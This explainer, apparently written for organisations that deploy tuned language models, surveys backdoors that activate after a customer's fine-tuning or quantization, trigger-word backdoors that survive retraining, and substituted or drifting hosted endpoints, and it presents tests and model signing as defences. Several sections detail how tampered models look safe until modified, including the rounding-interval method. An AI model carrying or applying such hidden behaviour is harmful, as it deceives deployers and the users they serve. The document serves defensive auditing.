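The attacker can't choose how a customer tunes the model, and this turns out to matter a great deal. The researchers repeated the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B with different settings, running each five times. These are the average shares of answers that mentioned McDonald's:

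| Customer's tuning | Medical data | Programming data | Mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: full fine-tuning for 2,000 steps | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate that rises gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate five times lower | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate twice as high | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
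| Plain gradient descent (SGD) as the optimizer | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to these choices, including LoRA and the learning rate. Their results support this for longer training, but much less for the other choices. Doubling the learning rate almost removed the advertising on two of the three datasets.

The bank uses LoRA, so it would probably see a weaker effect than the main reported figures show. But a support assistant that named a fast-food chain in one answer out of eleven would still embarrass the bank. The attacker in these tests also simulated only full fine-tuning. An attacker who expected customers to use LoRA could simulate that instead, and might get a stronger effect.

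The attack also worked, at lower rates, when customers used other kinds of training. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, the model advertised in 12% of its replies on average.

### What the tampering costs the attacker

Tampering lowered many of the models' benchmark scores. The advertising version of Phi-2 fell from 76.3% to 66.5% on the ARC science questions and from 56.7% to 51.3% on mathematics word problems. The version of Llama-3.2-3B that loses its refusals fell from 56.7% to 42.7% on a programming benchmark and from 68.5% to 56.4% on the mathematics problems, though it improved on ARC.

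The researchers consider these losses small. A bank that compared a supposed copy of Llama with Meta's original would probably notice a 14-point drop in programming. But an attacker can publish the model as something new, leaving no original to compare it with. The attacker can also make it better than competing models at one task. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a tampered model that scored 48% on a benchmark in Galician, a language most models handle poorly, compared with 42% for the ordinary model. After the tampered model was fine-tuned on medical questions, 92.3% of its answers contained advertising.

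### Exposing the behaviour before tuning

The bank may be able to trigger the behaviour before spending money on tuning, by compressing the model or adding random noise to its weights. When the researchers compressed the tampered Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits per weight, it advertised in 91.8% of its answers. Compression to 8 bits, which changes the weights much less, had no effect. Adding noise raised the rate to 99.1%, but half as much noise raised it to only 11.6%, so a tester should try several noise levels.

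The model seems to behave well only at or near the published weights. This must be partly because the attacker trained it to misbehave under noise, but that isn't the only reason, since a version trained without noise also advertised in 55.5% of its answers when quantized to 4 bits.

These checks take little effort and are worth running, but the evidence comes from one small model and one behaviour. An attacker who knew about them might train the model to behave well at 4 bits too, which the researchers didn't test. They also limited the attack to models with 3 billion weights or fewer because it needs so much computing power, so this work doesn't show how well it would succeed on an 8-billion-weight base like the bank's.

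### Models that change when compressed

Researchers have already demonstrated the compression attack on a model of that size. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed how to publish a language model that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) had demonstrated the idea on classifiers.

The attack exploits rounding. Many different weights round to the same compressed value, so an attacker can change the full-precision model without changing its compressed version at all. He proceeds in three steps:

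1. He fine-tunes a model to misbehave, and checks that it still misbehaves when compressed.
2. He calculates how far each weight can move without rounding to a different value.
3. He trains the misbehaviour out of the full-precision model, keeping every weight within those limits.

The simpler compression methods divide the weights into blocks and divide each block by its largest magnitude, $s$, so that every weight lies between −1 and 1. They then round each one to the nearest value on a fixed list. If $\alpha_j$ is the chosen value, and $\alpha_{j-1}$ and $\alpha_{j+1}$ are its neighbours on the list, the weight $w$ can lie anywhere in the range

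$$s\,\frac{\alpha_{j-1}+\alpha_j}{2} \;<\; w \;<\; s\,\frac{\alpha_j+\alpha_{j+1}}{2}$$

Suppose the list is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the largest weight in the block is 0.80. A weight of 0.42 becomes 0.42 / 0.80 = 0.525, which rounds to 0.5, so the compressed model uses 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. Any weight between 0.20 and 0.60 gives the same result. The attacker can move this weight from 0.42 to 0.25 while repairing the full-precision model, and the compressed model will still use 0.40. He leaves the largest weight unchanged so that $s$ stays the same. A real 4-bit list has 16 values, so the ranges are narrower, but he can do this with billions of weights at once.

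If the attacker stays within the limits, the repaired model compresses to exactly the original malicious model. Testing the full-precision model therefore does not reveal the compressed model's planted behaviour.

### From simple rounding to GGUF

The popular GGUF formats are harder to attack. Compressing a model into one involves searching for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error across a block of weights, so changing one weight can change how the others round. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) got around this by fixing the weights that mainly determine the scale and letting most of the others move only towards their rounded values. This doesn't guarantee an identical compressed model, but the model stayed close enough to preserve the behaviour.

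The table combines results from both studies. "Secure code" is the share of program completions in which a scanner found no vulnerability.

| Model and measure | Original | Tampered, full precision | Tampered, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% (8-bit) |
| Gemma-2b, replies naming McDonald's | 0% | 0.13% | 74.7% (4-bit) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, secure code | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% (4-bit GGUF) |
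| Llama-3.1-8B, replies naming McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% (4-bit GGUF) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, jailbreak success | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% (4-bit GGUF) |

At full precision, the tampered models often look safer than the originals, which would attract customers who care about safety. They also keep their general ability better than FAB's models did. The tampered Llama-3.1-8B that writes insecure code when compressed scored 65.7% at full precision on MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, compared with 65.9% for the original.

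The attacker doesn't need to know which GGUF format a customer will choose. Egashira and colleagues prepared one Llama-3.1-8B model for nine formats at once, from 2 to 6 bits. It named McDonald's in 24% to 86% of its replies, depending on the format, but in only 0.9% at full precision. An attack designed for GGUF also partly worked with two other compression methods, where the models still produced much more insecure code but hardly any advertising.

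This attack weakens two precautions that work against tampered GGUF files. The first is for the bank to make its own GGUF copy, but that activates the attack if the publisher's weights contain it. The second is to repeat someone else's compression and compare digests. The digests would match, because the person who compressed the model is usually honest and would produce the same malicious model as the bank.

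Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can break the attack, because it pushes many weights across a rounding boundary. On Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the 8-bit model's share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% without lowering its programming score, but ten times as much noise nearly destroyed its ability to program. The right amount also varies between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 noticeably reduced general performance. The bank would have to find the right amount by experiment, and the researchers warn that noise might have effects that benchmarks don't measure.

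Attackers have more options now than in 2024. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) uses a different training method, adversarial contrastive learning, both to plant the harmful behaviour and to remove it from the full-precision model. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) extends the idea to pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights that seem unimportant.

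Egashira and colleagues compressed the published models without tuning them first. If the bank merges an adapter before compressing, the merge will move some weights across rounding boundaries and may weaken the attack, but these experiments don't show by how much. Some companies instead compress the base and train or run a separate adapter on top of it, so they would be starting from the malicious version.

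### Ordinary backdoors after a customer's tuning

A base model can also contain a conventional backdoor, activated by a trigger phrase, that survives a deployer's own fine-tuning. In an early demonstration, *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor with rare triggers such as "cf" in BERT, an older language model, without knowing what customers would use it for. Models then tuned from it for ten kinds of task inherited the backdoor.

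Later results depend heavily on how the attacker chose the trigger. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made small models refuse to judge whether a film review was positive. They then tuned the models on clean reviews, followed by programming and mathematics. Tuning on the clean reviews alone cut the success rate of an ordinary trigger from 87% to 4% on Llama-3.2-1B, from 46% to zero on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 100% to 70% on the smallest model.

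Their own attack, P-Trojan, kept a success rate of 99% to 100% through both rounds on all three models. It searches for trigger words whose poisoned examples push the model in nearly the same direction as clean examples of the same task. The cosine similarity between the poisoned and clean gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.20 for an ordinary trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan's. When the directions agree, a customer who trains on clean reviews also strengthens the backdoor.

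The survival rate was near-perfect partly because the customer kept film reviews in the training data during the second round. Without them, success on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%. The bank would do something similar if it mixed in old examples to keep the model from forgetting an earlier task, which is a common and sensible practice.

A backdoor can partly survive fine-tuning on an unrelated task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), inputs of a certain length trigger the model to reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on news classification was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the backdoor.

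Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to remove backdoors from Qwen3-8B agents. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they plant a second backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one will disappear too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to cause the defender's planted action instead of the attacker's.

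Training the second backdoor away removed most of what remained of the original. In 35 of the 40 measured cases, the original then worked less than 5% of the time. This is promising for a bank that suspects its base model, but it is a special procedure, and the results don't show how much ordinary fine-tuning by a customer would remove. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, the defender's first step erased only about 36% of them.

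### The same idea in image models

Backdoors that take effect only after a customer fine-tunes the model also work outside language models. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) planted a backdoor in image classifiers, then hid it by retraining only some of the layers. The other layers kept traces of the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images then disturbed the balance between the retrained layers and the others, which reactivated the backdoor.

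In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) extended this to vision encoders, base models that turn images into numbers for other systems to use. Their backdoor stayed hidden until a customer tuned the whole encoder on clean images, and then worked up to 97% of the time when an image contained the attacker's faint pattern. Six of the seven defences they tried either failed to remove it reliably or made the model much worse. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected and repaired all five tampered models of the one type it supports.

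FAB did badly in the same tests, so an attack's success on small language models doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. The new attack is narrower, though, because the attacker must guess the customer's task. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers but the customer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the backdoor almost never worked.

### Testing the model that customers will use

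A publisher's safety report covers one set of weights at one precision. The bank usually serves a different model, because it adds an adapter and may then merge it into the weights and compress the result. Each of these steps can activate a behaviour that the publisher's tests could not have found, even if the tests were thorough and the publisher's staff honest. Testing the base model is still useful for rejecting a bad one early, but a good result doesn't show that the model the bank serves is safe.

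The bank should therefore run its release tests on the final files, after tuning, merging and compression, with the chat template and inference engine that customers will get. If an engineer later switches from a 5-bit format to a 4-bit one to save memory, the bank needs to run the tests again. Gloaguen's and Egashira's teams both recommend testing a model after its user has modified it. For FAB, the behaviour usually appeared within a few hundred tuning steps, so a short trial run can reveal it before the bank pays for a long one.

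These tests must cover more than banking, because a test limited to card fees could miss advertising in answers about other subjects. At the 8.8% rate that Gloaguen and colleagues measured after LoRA fine-tuning on medical data, 50 general questions would have a 99% chance of producing at least one advertisement. At the 3.6% rate for mathematics data, the bank would need about 126 questions for the same chance.

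The bank can interpret a worrying result by tuning a second base model from another publisher on the same conversations and comparing the two. If both models now answer some requests they used to refuse, the tuning data or settings are the likely cause. If only one does, the bank has a reason to suspect that base model, though it doesn't need to establish the cause before deciding not to deploy the model.

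Testing a fine-tuned model for the right behavior can still miss it if the attacker also makes that behavior depend on a particular word in the request. Gloaguen and colleagues built a model that advertised McDonald's only after a customer had fine-tuned it and only when a request contained "sudo", a common Linux command. After fine-tuning on programming data, the model named McDonald's in 68.1% of replies to requests containing that word and in 0.1% of replies to other requests.

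## Hosted models that change behind a fixed name

The bank can run those tests on its final files because it holds them. If it rents a tuned model from a provider, it has only the model's name, and the provider can change what runs behind that name the day after the tests. The model's behavior can change even without an attacker. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's own servers began causing its Claude models to give some users worse answers, and customers had no model files to check.

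### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so the engineers have to keep several versions of the service equivalent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces some of Claude's bad answers to one routing mistake and two faults on Google's chips.

The routing mistake began on 5 August, when some requests for the model Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load unintentionally sent more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same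 server as the first, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others had none. The share of requests misrouted was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong setting on its servers with Google chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain a Thai greeting, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days, and Sonnet 4 until engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

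The third fault was in the approximate search that the servers used to find the most probable next tokens quickly. The search was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. A workaround for a separate problem had hidden this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. Parts of the calculation ran at different precisions and ranked different tokens first. Engineers added the workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they fixed the precision problem, which exposed the search bug. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It did not publish the share of requests affected by either of the last two faults.

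Anthropic's benchmarks missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, and users reported different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. A customer running its own tests would have had the same difficulty. If the bank had sent 200 separate test requests in mid-August, it would have had about an 80% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, but it would probably have received only one or two worse answers, too few to notice.

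Anthropic has since switched to an exact search, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its live systems, because checks before release couldn't have caught a later change in routing. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers can't confirm that from the postmortem, but they can test the endpoint themselves.

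### Comparing two sets of answers

A tester can learn little from a single answer, because models choose tokens partly at random. The tester asks the same questions many times and compares the spread of answers with a reference. For an open model, the reference can come from a copy that the tester runs. The bank has no copy of a closed tuned model, but it can use answers it collected from the same endpoint when it first approved the model.

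Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use questions with only a few possible answers. Suppose the bank asks its model to pick one of three colours, 100 times in May and 100 times in August. These numbers are invented:

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| August | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Expected each month if nothing changed | 52.5 | 27.5 | 20 |

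The expected counts are the averages of the two months. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences from them, each divided by the expected count. Both months differ from the average by the same amounts, so

$$\chi^2 = 2\left(\frac{7.5^2}{52.5}+\frac{2.5^2}{27.5}+\frac{5^2}{20}\right)\approx 5.1$$

With three possible answers, the chance of a statistic of 5.1 or more when nothing has changed is about $e^{-5.1/2}$, or 8%. Testers usually want less than 5%, so the bank can't yet conclude that the model changed. If it had asked 200 times each month and got the same percentages, the statistic would have doubled to 10.2 and the chance would have fallen to 0.6%.

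Miao and colleagues ask five such questions 50 times each and combine the results, giving the most weight to the questions with the clearest differences. For the four models they examined in detail, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost under 5 cents. Collecting the reference answers, which the tester can reuse, cost at most another 96 cents.

Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so a tester can't simply count them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. Let $\bar{k}_{PP}$ be the average count for pairs of reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ for pairs from the endpoint, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ for mixed pairs. The statistic is

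$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, mixed pairs match about as often as pairs within a set, and $D$ is close to zero. If pairs within each set match in 12 positions on average but mixed pairs in only 9, $D$ is 6. To check whether that could be chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recomputes $D$ and repeats this many times. The test reports a difference if the original $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

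The method typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77.4% of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

### What audits of live endpoints have found

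In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven, or 35%, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Some differed as much as a different model would have. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that alter the output. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection. These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today.

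Later studies tracked endpoints over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. They requested one token in return, along with log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each leading candidate and so give more information than the token alone. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

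The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply. Two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these occurred because Together AI, according to its public changelog, had redirected requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a different model, `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`. A customer's program would have kept requesting the old name and receiving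 answers. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

Providers can have good reasons for such changes. New software or chips may make the service faster, compression cuts costs, and a provider may need to block a newly discovered way around the model's refusals. But some resellers appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise, which researchers call model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes unintentional cases in its definition, since the customer gets the wrong model either way.

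In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. For 11 of them, a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, pointed to a different model from the one advertised. On endpoints where the researchers knew which model was running, this test wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test missed 19% of substitutions. Two of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger version of the advertised model, which a reseller would have little reason to supply, so some of the mismatches may be errors.

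A match doesn't guarantee good answers either. The fingerprint test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The bank therefore needs to test both which model an endpoint seems to serve and how well it performs.

### Kimi's weights on other companies' servers

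Even an honest host with the right weights can get different results. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and users reported that benchmark scores from other companies' servers didn't match Moonshot's. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these cases to wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Moonshot began enforcing the right settings in its own service, then found further differences, which it described as widespread, between that service and other hosts.

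Moonshot now publishes a set of checks for hosts. One of them, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the resulting tool calls (the model's requests to use an outside program) with those from Moonshot's service. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* listed 1,958 tool calls for its own service and 1,703 for the host Fireworks, 13% fewer. Moonshot's own faster version made 1,984, so a small difference doesn't indicate a fault. Moonshot also competes with these hosts, so customers have reason to repeat the checks themselves.

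The checks include a mathematics exam that requires very long answers, because errors from compression or memory handling may not show up in short ones. Running all the checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a company would run them before choosing a host rather than hourly.

Chat templates caused problems here too. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of testing Kimi K2's tool calls on the vLLM inference engine, recommends using files from after the commits that updated the model's chat templates. A host pinned to an earlier commit would have kept the old template.

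### False alarms and missed changes

A sensitive test also reacts to harmless changes. Miao and colleagues kept the same model but changed its instructions slightly, for example by asking for lowercase answers. With DeepSeek Flash, changes this small set off the alarm in at least 99% of audits. Such an alarm still gives the bank a good reason to run its full tests, but it doesn't prove that anyone replaced the model.

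*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for the settings that honest hosts choose. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how unlikely that model would be to give each of the endpoint's answers. The method then corrects for any shift that affects all the answers and counts the answers that still stand out as unlikely. On 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time.

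They then simulated a provider that answers 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test, adjusted to tolerate the same variety of honest settings, never caught it in the comparisons. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* caught it only 7% of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so the bank can't use it on a closed tuned model.

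A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. Tests that resemble customers' ordinary questions are harder to recognise.

Rare faults are difficult to detect even at an honest provider. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing mistake, an audit of 250 requests would include about two misrouted ones. Continuous monitoring might reveal a backdoor added later, because retraining changes the model's probabilities even when the trigger is absent. However, Chauvin and colleagues found small LoRA updates much harder to detect than full fine-tuning. Comparing answers with earlier ones also can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. Hardware attestation could give the bank stronger evidence of what is running, but only if the provider offers it.

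### When the provider retires the base

A hosted tuned model also has an end date. OpenAI ties each tuned model to a dated version of its base, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and shuts both down on the same schedule. The date in the name fixes the base version, but the servers and software around it may still change.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of some of the same OpenAI models through its Foundry service, with different dates. The Microsoft dates below come from a post it published before April 2026, so they may have changed.

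| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| New training on GPT-4o ends | 6 January 2027 for the last eligible customers | No earlier than the end of September 2026 |
| Tuned GPT-4o stops working | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 stops working | 14 January 2027 | One year after training on it ends |

OpenAI dates its notice for these models 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. Under its general policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. The bank should therefore plan for three months' notice.

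OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and it will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI announced in its *Deprecations* that it would end new training on two older base models but let existing tuned models continue. OpenAI recommends that users of the current GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models switch to `gpt-6-luna`. Customers who switch after 6 January will have to guide that model with written instructions, because they won't be able to tune it through the same service.

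OpenAI's retirement page doesn't offer the tuned weights for download, or a digest of them. The only way it mentions to keep using a model after the shutdown is to rent dedicated capacity, which may be available to some customers. The bank can keep its own dataset and use it to tune another base model, but neither company promises that the result will behave like the old one. It will probably differ in some respects, since the two models Qi and colleagues tuned on the same examples lost their refusals to different degrees.

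### Testing the replacement

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs before switching. This is regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The bank can reuse its release tests and add tests for mistakes it has corrected.

Comparing only the two average scores can miss a problem. Suppose the old model answers 940 of 1,000 requests acceptably and the new one 910. That small drop of three percentage points could mean that 45 answers became unacceptable and 15 became acceptable. If neither model were better, each of those 60 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 comparisons. The bank should read all 45 worse answers, because a few wrong statements about disputed payments could matter more than many clumsy sentences. It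 should also repeat the requests several times, since either model may answer differently each time.

The bank needs to keep these tests and the old model's answers in its own storage. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them. The bank also needs to collect the old model's answers before the model is retired, because its deployments will then return only errors, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*.

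## Signing a base model and its tuned derivative

A company that switches from a hosted model to an open one may tune it or pay a contractor to do so, and will then again have model files to check. The digests used to check them often come from the same place as the files. A digital signature ties a file's digest to a person or organisation, wherever the file came from.

OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, launched version 1.0 of a program for signing models in 2025. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the program's file format as a standard that other software can use.

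### How OMS signs a folder of files

A model is usually a folder that contains weight files, a configuration, a tokenizer and a chat template. The signing program computes a digest for each file, writes a list of the file names and digests, and signs the list with a private key, a number that only the signer has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the list has changed. The list, the signature and the material for checking it go into one file beside the model, named `model.sig` by default. Signing takes little longer than hashing the files.

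Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the signer doesn't sign each file separately because somebody could then combine genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Signing only the weights is riskier still, because anyone can edit the other files afterwards. Arif and colleagues point out that the common practice of signing only some of the files doesn't stop their wrapper attack. Signing the whole release, including the wrapper, and verifying it when the service runs would stop the attack, but they say that open model hubs rarely do this.

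A public key doesn't identify its owner. The signer can prove their identity with a certificate from a recognised authority, or with Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a public key, and records the signing in a public log that only accepts additions. The signer has no long-lived private key for an attacker to steal. An automated training job can also sign under its own identity. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists Google Cloud and three build services that support this.

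To verify a model signed this way, the bank gives the program the folder, the signature file, the identity it expects and the login service that vouches for that identity. The program then makes four checks:

1. The signature matches the list and the public key.
2. The certificate names the expected identity.
3. The public log contains the signing.
4. Every file's digest, computed again, matches the list.

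Red Hat demonstrated this on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B. Verification succeeded on the signed copy and failed after the tester deleted its configuration file.

When the bank verifies a model's signature, it has to specify the correct signer identity. Someone who takes over a publisher's name on Hugging Face can sign their own model, and the signature will be valid, but for their identity rather than the publisher's. They can also leave the model unsigned, so the bank must treat a missing signature as a failure. Old releases keep their valid signatures, so the bank also needs to pin the version it tested.

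*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it. It also describes the danger of a malicious distributor altering the model as "completely eliminated", but that is true only if the bank learns the expected identity from someone other than the distributor.

### Who signs models now

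NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The instructions tell users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's own service. An intruder who controlled that service could perhaps replace all three, though a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's deployment software, NIM, automatically checks downloads against checksums, but verifying the signature is a separate step.

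The signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue include Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA made the signature, so the user relies on NVIDIA's handling of the files between Meta and the catalogue.

IBM signs its Granite models, which Hugging Face distributes, and publishes the verification instructions on its own website. An attacker would therefore have to change both sites to mislead a careful user. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives an IBM email address as the Sigstore identity for models up to version 4.2. From version 5.0, IBM uses a certificate that traces back to DigiCert, which also certifies many other organisations, so users have to compare the certificate fingerprints that the verification program prints with the three that IBM lists. A script that checked only for a success message might accept a model signed by another DigiCert customer. IBM still calls model signing experimental.

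Google has tried to make signing effortless on Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. This would expose an impostor using a different account, but a model uploaded with a stolen password would automatically get a valid signature. If a registry let strangers take over abandoned account names, they might inherit the signing identity as well.

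There doesn't seem to be a public count of models with OMS signatures. The nearest figures are from 2023 and cover a different kind of signature, on individual commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits that publishers made to Hugging Face models that year. About 1,240 had signatures, and 296 of those signatures were valid, about one for every 6,800 commits. The researchers couldn't find out why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys.

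Maven Central, a registry for Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had them that year. The other three registries in the study let publishers choose whether to sign, and no more than 1% of files were signed on any of them. Better signing software will therefore probably not make signed models common unless a large registry requires signatures or adds them automatically.

### A worked record for a tuned model

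The publisher's signature covers only the published files. CoSAI recommends a new signature after every change, including fine-tuning and quantization, with each one linked to the model before it. Suppose a contractor tunes the bank's base model and supplies this record, with invented and shortened digests:

| Item | Digest | What the bank can check | What rests on the contractor's word |
|---|---|---|---|
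| Base model | `3fa1...` | It matches the publisher's signed release | Training started from it |
| Dataset | `8c02...` | It matches the 20,000 conversations the bank approved | Training used this file and no other |
| Training code | `51de...` | It matches the code the bank has read | This code ran without changes |
| Settings | `b77a...` | The adapter has the stated rank of 16 | The seed, learning rate and number of steps |
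| Adapter | `e940...` | It matches the file the bank received | Training produced it as described |
| Merged model | `07c5...` | Repeating the merge gives the same digest | Nothing, if the bank can repeat the merge exactly |

The bank has to take the contractor's word for only one step, the training itself. If the contractor refuses to share the dataset, the bank can't check the dataset either, because it needs the file to verify the digest.

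Cesarano and Monperrus also note that nobody can reconstruct a training run's history afterwards, so the only authoritative record is one made during the run. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends adding the dataset's digest to a public log before training starts. If the bank complained about the model in June, the contractor then couldn't present a cleaned-up file as the one it had registered in April. However, the contractor could still have trained the model on a different file from the one it registered. *Sentry* (2025) also covers datasets, by extending Sigstore-style model signatures to them.

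CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. If the training job signs the adapter under its own identity, an employee who later replaces the file in the registry can update the recorded digest but can't make the job sign the replacement. The bank should make sure the same employee can't start a training job under that identity.

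### SLSA provenance and AI bills of materials

The bank and the contractor can use an existing format for this record, the SLSA provenance statement. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software was built. The statement identifies an output by its digest and lists the inputs, the settings and the service that built it. For a tuned model, the output is the adapter and the build is the training run.

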